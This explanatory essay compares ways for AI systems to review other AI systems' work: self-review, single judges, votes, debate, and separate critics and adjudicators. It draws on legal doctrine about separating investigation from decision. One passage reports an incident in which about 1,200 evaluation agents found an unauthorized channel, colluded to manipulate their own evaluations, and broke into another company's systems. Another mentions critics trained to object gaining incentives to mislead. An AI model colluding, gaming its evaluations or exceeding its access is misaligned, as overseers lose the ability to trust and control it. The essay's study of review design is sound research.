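# Separating fault-finding from the final decision when AI systems review AI work

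## Finding faults and deciding the outcome are different jobs

In AI review of AI work, one AI system checks what another has produced, such as a proof, a program or a research report, before anyone relies on it. The practice has spread because AI systems produce work faster than people can check it. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, for example, Shurui Liu (2026) observes that AI systems now write mathematics papers much faster than human referees can read them. Any such review involves two jobs, looking for faults and deciding whether the work passes. Courts and government agencies often give comparable jobs to different people. In AI review, a single model usually does both in one reading, but some researchers and companies now separate the jobs in the hope of a more reliable decision.

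### One false step in a proof

Hard2Verify is a test set of AI-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, in which experts have marked each step right or wrong. In one problem, a large rectangle is cut into finitely many smaller ones so that no point is a corner of three of them. An ant walks from the bottom-left corner of the large rectangle to the top-right. At each move, it chooses a small rectangle and goes from one of its corners to a neighboring corner. The task is to prove that the ant must choose some rectangle at least twice.

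One AI-written solution starts from the claim that every cut runs all the way across, so the small rectangles form parallel strips. Its argument is that if a vertical cut stopped partway, the rectangle above or below the stopping point would also have a corner there, and three rectangles would share a corner. The later steps count the ant's moves on the assumption that the strips exist.

They need not exist. For example, a square can be cut horizontally across the middle and then vertically through only its lower half. The vertical cut ends at the center of the square, which is a corner of both lower rectangles but lies partway along the bottom side of the upper one. The pieces satisfy the problem's condition but are not strips. The test set originally listed the solution as valid. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, caught the false step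 when they rechecked the labels, and a human expert confirmed the correction.

To find this fault, a reviewer has to doubt a plausible sentence that nothing in the text singles out, but drawing three rectangles is enough to confirm it. Someone must also decide whether the fault matters. It does here, because the rest of the proof depends on the strips and no local repair would fix the proof.

The AI system that wrote the proof is the *author* (researchers also say generator, proposer or prover). A *critic* looks for faults and reports them but does not decide the outcome. Each item in its report is an *alleged fault*, because it may be real, trivial or invented. *Validation* means checking whether an alleged fault is real and serious enough to matter. The *adjudicator* receives the critic's report and decides whether the work passes. Shurui Liu compares this sequence to how a human referee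 works, first suspecting a step and then checking whether the error is real and fatal.

The two jobs call for different levels of suspicion. Nie and colleagues tell their critic to lean toward reporting a doubtful step whenever the proof depends on it, because another model will check the report. They tell that second model that wrongly failing a proof is worse than missing a fault. A single reviewer has to use the same level of suspicion for both jobs.

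### Five ways to review the same proof

In *self-review*, the author rereads its own proof and reports whether it is correct. The author may again see the strips as inevitable, for the same reason it did the first time.

A *single judge* is one model, separate from the author, that both looks for faults and decides the outcome. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) contains a typical prompt, which tells the model to analyze the solution in detail, point out any flaws, and finish with a verdict of correct or incorrect. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this arrangement as a function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the work, $C$ is the supplied context and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. If the judge notices the strip claim, the objection appears somewhere in its reasoning, but no second reader tests it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not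 an Oracle* (2026) objects that one pass has to gather the facts, weigh them favorably, weigh them critically and rule, so the favorable and critical readings are never really tested against each other.

A *panel* collects verdicts from several judges, or from one judge run several times, and counts them. The count can follow a majority. It can also be stricter, failing the work if any judge votes to fail it, or more lenient, failing it only if all do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a majority. Take three independent calls, each of which reaches the right verdict with probability $p$. All three are right with probability $p^3$, and exactly two are right with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, so the majority is right with probability

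$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

A judge that is right 70% of the time on a given proof therefore yields a majority that is right 78% of the time, but if the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35% of the time. So if most calls wrongly accept the strip claim, adding calls makes the wrong verdict more likely. Using different models helps only as far as their mistakes differ, and models often have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to get the same things wrong. A vote also discards reasons, so the one panelist that found the three rectangles counts no more than any other.

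With a *critic followed by an adjudicator*, that panelist's discovery can determine the outcome. The critic reports that the strip claim is false and supplies the three rectangles. The adjudicator then reads the problem, the proof and the report, and decides whether to accept the proof. This setup can fail in new ways, since the critic may miss the fault or invent others, and the adjudicator may accept a bad objection or reject a good one.

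In *debate*, AI systems argue before the adjudicator, who then decides. In its fuller form, the author replies to the critic, for example by conceding the counterexample but arguing that the later steps hold without it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models with an AI judge's scores, names the formats by their turns. In A, the judge sees only the author's solution. In AB, it also sees a critique, and in ABA, it sees the author's reply as well. The paper calls both AB and ABA debate, although AB has the same structure as a critic followed by an adjudicator.

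Designs also differ in whether the critic may agree with the author. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic take either side in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A critic that has to object will object to sound proofs too, so the adjudicator learns nothing from the fact that it objected and must judge whether the objection holds up.

### Ruling on the work or on each alleged fault

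"Critic followed by adjudicator" describes two different procedures. In Elasky and colleagues' design, the adjudicator reads the answer and the critique, then rules on the whole answer. In Nie and colleagues' design, the adjudicator considers one alleged fault at a time, with the full problem and solution in view, and labels it not real, minor or substantial. A fixed rule then fails the work if at least one alleged fault is labelled substantial and passes it otherwise.

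Suppose a critic makes three complaints about the ant proof: that the strip claim is false, that a later line names the wrong rectangle in an obvious slip, and that the author forgot the case where the ant leaves the large rectangle. The second complaint is true but harmless. The third is invented, because every move joins corners of small rectangles, so the ant cannot leave the large one. Under the fixed rule, the proof fails because of the first complaint. It would have passed if the critic had made only the other two.

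An adjudicator that rules on the whole work can notice the strip claim even if the critic missed it, but it can also agree that a fault is real and still pass the work because the rest looks impressive. Neither can happen when the adjudicator rules only on each alleged fault. The review can then catch only the faults the critic alleged, and a single mistaken confirmation fails a sound proof. That risk grows with the number of allegations.

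Ruling on each fault separately also requires a written standard for how serious a fault is. Nie and colleagues use different standards for different material. Omitting a nontrivial argument that the result needs is a substantial fault in an olympiad solution, but it can be minor in an expert's proof sketch if the sketch gives a coherent route to the claim. A false claim that the argument depends on is substantial under either standard.

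*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* proposes, but does not test, a mixed design for code review. A confirmed critical resource leak, such as memory that a program takes and never releases, caps the robustness score at 2 out of 5. The adjudicator confirms the leak and still weighs everything else.

Calling one prompt "critic" and another "judge" is not enough to produce either kind of split. The survey by You et al. excludes systems that have only role names, additional calls or voting, because these do not amount to a checking process unless a later step uses what an earlier check found.

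### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can pass work that is wrong (a *false acceptance*) or fail work that is right (a *false rejection*). Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI-written proofs of hard problems, 10 of which are right, and correctly judges 80% of the right proofs and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Reviewer passes it | Reviewer fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof is right | 8 | 2 (false rejections) | 10 |
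| Proof is wrong | 18 (false acceptances) | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is 18 out of 90 and the false rejection rate is 2 out of 10, so both are 20%. (Papers that count right work as the "positive" class call the false rejection rate FNR, the false negative rate. Their TNR, the true negative rate, is one minus the false acceptance rate.)

This reviewer gets 80 of the 100 verdicts right, while one that fails every proof without reading it gets 90 right. Nie and colleagues raise this objection to accuracy as a measure for difficult research problems, where right answers are rare. The invented reviewer is clearly useful, because a mathematician who reads only the proofs it passes will read 26 to find 8 good ones, or about three per good proof instead of ten. The reviewer that fails everything loses every good proof, as its false rejection rate of 100% shows.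 A study of AI review therefore has to report both rates.

Some researchers want a single number all the same. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of the shares of right and wrong items that a judge classifies correctly. That comes to 80% for the reviewer in the table and 50%, no better than a coin, for the one that fails everything. The average gives the two error rates equal weight, however, and users may not. Pei Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, a study of AI review of credit memos, attaches a cost to each error instead. Applied to whole pieces of work, the expected cost per piece is

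$$E = w\,a\,c_a + (1-w)\,r\,c_r,$$

where $w$ is the share of work that is wrong, $a$ and $r$ are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, and $c_a$ and $c_r$ are what one error of each kind costs. For the reviewer in the table this gives $0.18\,c_a + 0.02\,c_r$, against $0.10\,c_r$ for failing everything. The reviewer is worth having only if losing a right proof costs more than 2.25 times as much as passing a wrong one. That condition is easy to meet when the right proof would be a discovery and harder to meet when the wrong work is software about to go live.

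Most reviewers can also trade one error for the other by becoming stricter or more lenient, which gives each reviewer a curve of possible error rates. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that comparing two judges at their default settings compares arbitrary points on two different curves. This matters here because adding a critic could just make an adjudicator more likely to reject work, whether right or wrong. False acceptances would fall and false rejections would rise, and a stricter prompt might have done the same for less money. One remedy is to hold one error rate fixed. Nie and colleagues cap false rejections at a rate such as 5% and test which reviewer rejects the most wrong work within that limit.

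### What could explain a gain

Do a critic and a separate adjudicator let through less incorrect work than self-review, a single judge or a vote, when every method rejects the same share of correct work and costs the same to run? Pei Liu notes that a team of AI reviewers usually differs from a single reviewer in more than how the work is divided. Any gain could therefore come from the separate roles, different models, extra computing or extra information.

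An experimenter can isolate the effect of the roles by running every reviewer on the same model. *Debate as Reward* (2026), a paper on AI judges of research ideas, does this in its tests of individual roles, changing only the role instructions and who reads whose output. Adding a role still adds model calls, so this design controls for the model but not for the amount of computation.

When the critic is a more capable model than the adjudicator, as in the pairings that Elasky and colleagues chose, an improvement may mean only that a better model has looked at the work. The natural control is to have the stronger model judge alone. Anyone who wants the best available review should insist on that control. But some researchers use a weak adjudicator as a stand-in for people overseeing systems more capable than themselves. They have a reason not to let the stronger model decide, so their proper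 baseline is the weak judge working alone.

Computing is easier to equalize, though there is more than one way to count it. Pei Liu matches a team of three agents with three runs of a single agent. Nie and colleagues count tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and compare voting with their own method using the same total number of tokens. The same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens. For example, three full reviews of a long proof can use far more than one review and two brief checks.

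Of the possible sources of a gain, extra information is the one experimenters most easily introduce by accident. In some debate experiments the debaters can read a passage that the adjudicator cannot, so a critic that quotes from it gives the adjudicator new evidence, and a gain may have little to do with argument. Elasky and colleagues avoid this by showing the adjudicator the whole problem and the proposed answer. The same problem arises when a critic can run code, and the fair comparison is then with a single judge that has the same tools.

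Withholding information can also matter. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, gives the same job to two critics, one that has followed earlier drafts and one that has not. In Pei Liu's experiment, dividing six requirements among three agents also hides four of them from each agent. Another version of the team keeps the division of work but shows every agent the full list, to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of hiding requirements.

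The comparison procedure can also be flawed. Debate studies often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. If the experimenters assign the answer, the consultant may have to defend one it would never have proposed, which makes debate look better by comparison. Elasky and colleagues have the consultant defend its own answer, and in some preliminary runs they add a second consultant so that consultancy involves as much answer-writing as debate.

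## Why courts and agencies separate investigating from deciding

Until 1950, one immigration official could conduct nearly all of a US deportation case. When no separate prosecutor attended, a "presiding inspector" questioned the person facing deportation, cross-examined that person's witnesses and presented the government's evidence. The same inspector could add a new charge, hear the evidence on it, and then draft the findings and the order for the Commissioner of Immigration. In 1950, the Supreme Court ruled in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* that this practice went against a purpose of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies decide cases. Congress had meant to curb the harm of combining prosecution with judgment.

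The inspector resembles a single AI judge that looks for faults and rules on them in one pass. Lawyers, economists and psychologists give different reasons why this arrangement causes problems, and some of those reasons depend on human traits that AI models may not share.

### What the US statute forbids

Lawyers call the remedy *separation of functions*. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (5 U.S.C. § 554(d)) bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case for an agency from helping to decide that case or a factually related one, or advising the people who do. The official who hears the evidence may not work under investigators or prosecutors, and may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part.

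Investigators may still appear "as witness or counsel in public proceedings". A lawyer who has spent a year building a case against a company can argue it at the hearing, where the company can answer, but cannot help write the decision afterwards.

The ban does not cover applications for initial licenses, or disputes over the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers. It also exempts the agency itself and the members of its governing body. *Separation of Functions* (1984) explains that the ban thus restricts only staff below the agency's heads. The commissioners who run an agency can therefore vote to bring a complaint and later vote on whether it succeeds.

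Congress left some proceedings outside the section, including those that turn solely on inspections, tests or elections, and those in which a court will later try the law and the facts afresh. A separate decision-maker would add little in either case, because a test result leaves little to judge and a new trial brings in a new judge. By the same reasoning, an AI adjudicator adds little when running a program settles whether it works.

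### When the same people may do both

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Murchison* (1955) concerned a Michigan judge who sat alone and in secret as a "one-man grand jury", questioning witnesses about gambling and police bribery in Detroit. He concluded that one witness, a policeman named Murchison, had lied. Another witness, White, refused to answer without a lawyer. The judge charged both men with contempt, tried them himself in open court and convicted them.

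The Supreme Court overturned the convictions, reasoning that someone who has helped to bring a charge cannot be wholly disinterested in whether it succeeds. When Murchison's lawyer asked for a delay, the judge had replied that in the meantime "we could do some checking and investigating ourselves". The Court also objected to the judge's use of private knowledge. He had convicted White partly for an insolent manner in the secret session, which the record did not show and the defense could not test by cross-examination. Three justices dissented, pointing out that nobody had shown the judge was biased and that judges had long punished contempt they witnessed themselves.

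Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) limited this reasoning. Wisconsin's medical examining board had held a closed hearing to investigate Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. The suspected offenses included practicing under another name and splitting fees. The board then scheduled a second hearing to decide whether to suspend Larkin's license. A lower court blocked that hearing, reasoning that the board could not fairly rule on charges from its own investigation, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

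The Court held that anyone who objects to such a combination must overcome a presumption that officials are honest and show that the risk of prejudgment is too high. It read *Murchison* as a case about a judge who had joined the prosecution and relied on impressions that nobody could test. Judges routinely issue arrest warrants and then preside over the trials. A charge requires only probable cause, while the final ruling follows a hearing where the accused can present evidence. The board could therefore clear Larkin without admitting that it had been wrong to charge him. The Court doubted that officials were generally so "psychologically wedded" to their complaints that they could not change their minds. It based this view on precedent and the presumption of honesty, rather than on any measurement of how often they do.

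The Court also considered how disruptive it would be to ban combining the two roles. It recalled an earlier case in which it had allowed one Social Security examiner both to gather the facts of a disability claim and to decide it, and had warned that a ban "would bring down too many procedures".

*Withrow* treats the review of one's own decision as a separate problem. The Court noted that where the law requires a second look at an initial decision, earlier cases had required it to come from someone other than the original decision-maker. Self-review by an AI author is closer to that situation than to Larkin's, because the author has already settled on the work it is checking. After the lower court ruled, and before the Supreme Court did, the Wisconsin board began to separate investigating from deciding by assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others away from it.

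In 2016 the Court reached the opposite result in the case of a Pennsylvania prosecutor named Castille, who had been personally involved in the decision to seek the death penalty against a man named Williams and later, as a judge, took part in a ruling against him. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2016), five justices found an impermissible risk of bias when a judge had earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision". SCOTUSblog lists the psychological risks the Court distinguished: a former accuser may keep a personal interest in the outcome, stay attached to an earlier position, want to look consistent, or give too much weight to what they privately know about the case.

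### The European Commission as prosecutor and judge

EU competition law is designed so that the European Commission investigates companies it suspects of breaking the rules, brings the charges and decides whether to fine them. The EU's courts can review its decisions. In *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function*, Wouter Wils (2004) compared this system with the American one, in which the Department of Justice has to persuade a federal court. He asked which is more accurate and which costs less to run.

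Wils traces the risk of prosecutorial bias to three causes. The first is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. The second is hindsight bias and the wish to justify past effort, since officials who have spent years on a case do not want to conclude that it had no merit. The third is officials' wish to show a high level of enforcement activity, which dropping a case does not help them do.

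All three push toward finding an infringement. The equivalent error in AI review is a false rejection, where a reviewer who has built a case against the work won't drop the case. Self-review tends toward false acceptance, because the author is attached to its own proof. The legal experience therefore gives a reason to expect that taking the decision away from the critic will save sound work from bad objections, but much less reason to expect that it will catch more faulty work.

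Slater, Thomas and Waelbroeck argued for reform in *Competition law proceedings before the European Commission* (2008). They quote the OECD's concern that combining investigation and decision may "dampen internal critique". They argued that companies facing fines of nearly a billion euros were in effect facing criminal charges, and that European human rights law entitled them to an independent tribunal, or at least to a court that would fully re-examine the decision. Wils, a Commission official as well as an academic, later concluded in *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System* that the right to a fair trial, as the European Court of Human Rights interpreted it in *Jussila* and *Menarini*, gave no grounds for abandoning the combined system. His conclusion is about what the law requires, and a lawful procedure can still be less accurate than one that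 separates the two roles.

The Commission has also added an internal "peer review", which gives a "fresh pair of eyes" to all or part of a case (European Commission, 2021). The peer reviewers test the investigators' allegations, much as validation does in AI review. Documents prepared for these internal checks are generally kept out of the file that the accused company can see, so the company cannot answer what the reviewers write.

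### Who has a reason to look for the evidence?

The legal arguments concern how investigators weigh what they have found. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole consider the earlier question of who has a reason to search. A simplified version of their model shows the problem.

Suppose an official can change a policy in direction A, change it in direction B or leave it alone. A search for evidence in favor of either direction costs the searcher $K$ and succeeds with probability $x$, independently of the search for the other. If evidence turns up for only one direction, the official follows it. If it turns up for both or neither, the policy stays as it is. The official cannot observe how hard anyone searched, can base pay only on the decision, and cannot fine anybody.

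Take a single investigator first. Paying for an unchanged policy would reward doing nothing, so the official pays a sum $w$ if the policy changes in either direction. An investigator who searches one side earns $w$ with probability $x$. One who searches both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability $2x(1-x)$. The second search therefore adds

$$2x(1-x) - x = x(1-2x)$$

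to the chance of being paid. The gain is small because the second search can also undo the first: evidence for B cancels the evidence for A, and the payment disappears. To make both searches worthwhile, the official has to offer at least $w = K/[x(1-2x)]$. If $x$ is one half or more, no payment is large enough.

The official could instead hire two advocates and pay each one only if the decision goes that advocate's way. When both search, each wins with probability $x(1-x)$, so a prize of $K/[x(1-x)]$ is enough. With a search cost of \$100 and a 30% chance of success, the single investigator needs a prize of about \$833 and collects it 42% of the time, at an expected cost to the official of \$350. Each advocate needs a prize of about \$476 and collects it 21% of the time, so the expected cost of both is \$200, which exactly covers their searches. The advocates are cheaper because neither loses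 anything by finding evidence that hurts the other side.

The result depends on the official being unable to pay for the evidence itself. If the official could check each finding and pay for the sound ones, a single investigator would have a reason to look for evidence on both sides.

Opposed advocates also create a problem, because an advocate who finds evidence for the other side gains by hiding it. The official will then see it only if the opponent finds it too. A single investigator can also have a reason to hide evidence, since one who has found evidence for both sides gets paid by hiding half of it. But an advocate's incentive to conceal is built into the job, and relying on the opponent to find the evidence fails when one side has better access to the facts or more skill in finding them.

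### Experiments on adversaries and dissenters

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested adversarial procedure in the laboratory. For *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), they and Allan Lind had participants judge an assault case after leading some of them to expect a particular outcome. Some participants heard the evidence from two opposed presenters and others from one neutral presenter. The expectation influenced the verdict less when two opponents presented the evidence.

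A second experiment by the same three researchers, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), studied how lawyers search for evidence. Participants who played lawyers obtained facts about a case and chose when to stop. Those who represented one side searched harder when the early facts were unfavorable to their client, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model would predict. But the extra searching also made a lopsided case look more evenly balanced than it was. An AI critic that keeps searching until it finds something to criticize could similarly make a sound proof look more doubtful than it is.

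*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which a member was assigned to argue the opposing side. The researchers tested three versions of the assigned role, including one in which the others knew that the devil's advocate really held the view. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. These results concern how people think about a problem and do not show that groups with a sincere dissenter reach correct verdicts more often.

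Most AI critics resemble the devil's advocate because they are prompted to look for faults. Elasky and colleagues' critic is closer to a sincere dissenter because it can also side with the author, so its objections reflect an actual assessment.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

Investigators can become attached to a case they have built, and AI reviewers plausibly have a similar problem. A language model produces text in sequence, and each new piece depends on what came before. If a model writes three objections and then gives its verdict in the same call, those objections are part of its input. Designers can remove much of this influence more easily than a court can, since an official cannot forget an investigation. They can ask for the verdict in a new call to the model, which carries over nothing from the last one unless someone passes it on.

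Habits from training are harder to remove because they persist from one call to the next. *Prosecuting from the bench* (Berryessa et al., 2023) proposes a similar process in judges who used to be prosecutors, who may be biased by attitudes they absorbed in that job as well as by confirmation bias. The paper models where bias might come from but does not measure its size. It suggests caution about training a model to find faults and then reusing it as the adjudicator under a new prompt.

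The objection in *Murchison* to private knowledge applies to AI review with little change. If a critic has run a program and seen it crash, the adjudicator needs to see the input and the output, and so does the author if the procedure allows a reply. The three rectangles that refute the strip claim in the ant proof are not private knowledge, because any reader can draw them.

Opposed incentives carry over to AI review only if somebody creates them. A model that answers a prompt receives no pay and gains nothing from idleness, so telling one copy to attack the work and another to defend it changes their instructions but not their incentives. Training can create incentives, because developers reward some outputs over others and the model adapts. A critic rewarded only when the adjudicator rejects the work is close to Dewatripont and Tirole's advocate, including the incentive to mislead. If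 the developers already know which faults are real, they can reward accurate reports directly, and the economic case for opposed advocates weakens. Training can also recreate Wils's third bias. An AI critic has no career to advance, but developers who score it by the number of faults it reports give it a similar incentive to always find some.

The weakest part of the analogy is the assumption that the two reviewers are different people. A replacement judge has different knowledge and makes different mistakes, but a second copy of the same model has the same knowledge and differs only in its instructions. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, therefore concludes that agreement among many such agents may be weak evidence. He recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having them record their assessments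 before seeing each other's. Separating the jobs can still help when both reviewers are the same model, because confirming a counterexample is easier than thinking of one, but it cannot add knowledge that the model lacks. Experiments have measured how often models share mistakes, and the results are also relevant to voting.

*Withrow* also suggests that a second hearing may protect people more than a second decision-maker does. Larkin would have faced the same board, but he would have had a chance to answer its evidence. The equivalent in AI review would be to let the author reply and then have the same critic reconsider. If an experiment added both a new adjudicator and an author's reply, we couldn't tell which one produced any gain.

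### Proposals for separated powers among AI agents

Several writers have recently proposed constitutions for groups of AI agents, borrowing from the separation of powers in government. Most of these constitutions separate doing the work from checking it, which is different from separating the critic from the adjudicator.

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to systems in which an agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own actions. He divides these powers among three branches. One sets the rules and the terms of a task, another carries out the task within secure computing enclaves, and a third verifies the output before release. The third branch still combines fault-finding with judgment, because it both looks for anomalies and rules on results, although it can escalate disputes to a separate judicial body. Ruan illustrates the scheme with a "design-level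 case study" of cross-border financial settlement, which traces how a task would pass through the system but does not measure whether the checks catch errors.

In a later design, Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026), agents write the rules as programs on a public blockchain, ordinary software carries out tasks under those rules, and humans adjudicate. This is closer to a critic followed by an adjudicator, because automatic monitors can flag and freeze suspect work while the responsible humans impose sanctions. Agents must also commit their work to a permanent record before evaluation starts, so that they cannot invent a history afterwards. The paper includes a preregistered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents that share a limited pool of resources. It tests whether they divide labor, govern themselves and stay aligned with their owners' goals, so even a clear success would not show whether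 separate reviewers judge a piece of work more accurately.

In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno offer a conceptual framework rather than a system to test. They argue that the architecture of a group of AI agents also determines who can see what, who has to prove what, and who can contest a decision. By that standard, a diagram that labels one agent "critic" and another "judge" is incomplete unless it also shows what evidence each one receives and whether the work's author can reply.

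Separating the roles also requires rules about who can talk to whom. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorized channel. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked. US law addresses a milder form of this problem by barring hearing officials from consulting privately about disputed facts. Giving AI reviewers no private channel is a stronger safeguard than instructing them to stay independent, and at least one working review system also gives its agents permissions that don't overlap.

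Törnberg's proposals include separating the production of research from its evaluation, and separating judgments about whether a finding is sound from judgments about how much attention it deserves. He has built some of them into MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents, but reports no results from it. He treats the value of separation as an open question and proposes testing it by running matched populations of agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, under different rules. One test he suggests is giving the agents manuscripts with known errors.

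## Review without a separate adjudicator: self-review, one judge or a vote

Researchers have tested self-review, single judges and votes on work with known errors. Using a critic and a separate adjudicator takes more compute than self-review or a single judge, and about as much as a small vote, so it is worth doing only if it beats the best version of each. Self-review takes the least compute, but it did badly in careful tests in 2023.

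### When a model revises its own answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review included in the prompt. The model got no help from tools, people or other models. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of self-review. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

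Some earlier papers had reported large gains from similar procedures, but their experiments used the answer key to stop revisions once an answer was right, so the model revised only wrong answers. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% this way. Repeated guessing on a multiple-choice test explains some of the rise. The contrast also shows that although the model could often produce a better answer, it couldn't tell whether its current answer needed replacing, which is the decision an adjudicator makes.

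Rewording the review prompt didn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama 2, and the one that did the least harm on the math problems after one round did the most harm on CommonSenseQA.

Newer models are better at self-correction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on models including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Pooled across models, self-correction raised scores on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where it removed about two-thirds of the errors. In a SAT problem, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula.

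The paper also counts improved and worsened answers separately, because an average can hide the ones that got worse. The examples below include BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. All figures are percentages of the questions in each test.

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
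| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, BBEH without answer choices | 38.2 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 43.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

On the multiple-choice reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score barely moved because it corrected almost as many wrong answers. On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Within BBEH, too, self-correction tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check. A model that can substitute values into a formula has an objective reason to keep a right answer, which it lacks when it can only reread an argument and rely on its impression.

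These experiments measure revision, which is only indirect evidence about review. An author that replaces a wrong answer with a right one may have found a fault, or it may have solved the problem again and happened to get it right. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures error detection and correction separately in some older models. Claude recognized only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them when it revised, so it corrected many errors it had not recognized.

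The same experiment then gave models their own unvalidated guesses about where their errors were. Compared with giving no guesses, this lowered Claude's correction rate from 29.1% to 12.8% and GPT-3.5's from 26.8% to 15.5%. The guesses may have pointed to the wrong steps or drawn the models back into the faulty reasoning.

### Missed faults and false alarms

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured reviewers' verdicts directly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 competition math problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions without seeing the answer key: Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b, which is from a different model family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. Gemini revised each solution that a reviewer rejected.

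| Reviewer | Wrong answers accepted (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Right after revision (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author itself | 7 (15%) | 18 (35%) | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 (44%) | 1 (2%) | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 (96%) | 0 | 52 |

The author reviewed its own work more harshly than any other reviewer did, although a bias toward its own work would predict the opposite. The review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, but this did little damage only because the author kept 15 of them. It changed the other three to wrong answers.

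Tanveer concludes that the reviewer from another family chose its targets better. But averaging each reviewer's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers gives 75% for self-review and 77% for gpt-oss-20b. Much of the difference is therefore in strictness, and a more lenient prompt might have brought self-review closer to the other model's error rates. gpt-oss-20b also looked more lenient than it was because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances. The difference in final accuracy, 64 against 58, is small enough to be chance. The experiment does clearly show that a reviewer far weaker than the author adds nothing.

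One explanation for missed faults is that models treat their own text differently from text from other sources. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports Tsui's 2025 finding that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the identical error when it comes from a user or a tool. The average "blind spot" across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's output reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could correct these errors but weren't doing so.

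*Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that the 14 were all non-reasoning models. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often write such words without prompting. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases like "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

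Lu and colleagues consider an author that keeps producing answers until a reviewer accepts one. They define the reviewer's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that would have been right without review. If 10 of 100 proofs are right and a reviewer accepts 26, including 8 of the right ones, its gain is about 21 percentage points. Across the 37 models in the study, self-review brought the smallest gains and review by a model from another family the largest. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from reviewing themselves, probably because they had already fixed the errors they could detect.

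In the two Qwen families, training for reasoning made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, while it improved their judgment of other families' answers. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to check their own solutions, and even small models became much more accurate at it. They also got better at checking another model's solutions. How well self-review works therefore depends partly on what developers train for, and results from models not trained to check their own work may understate it.

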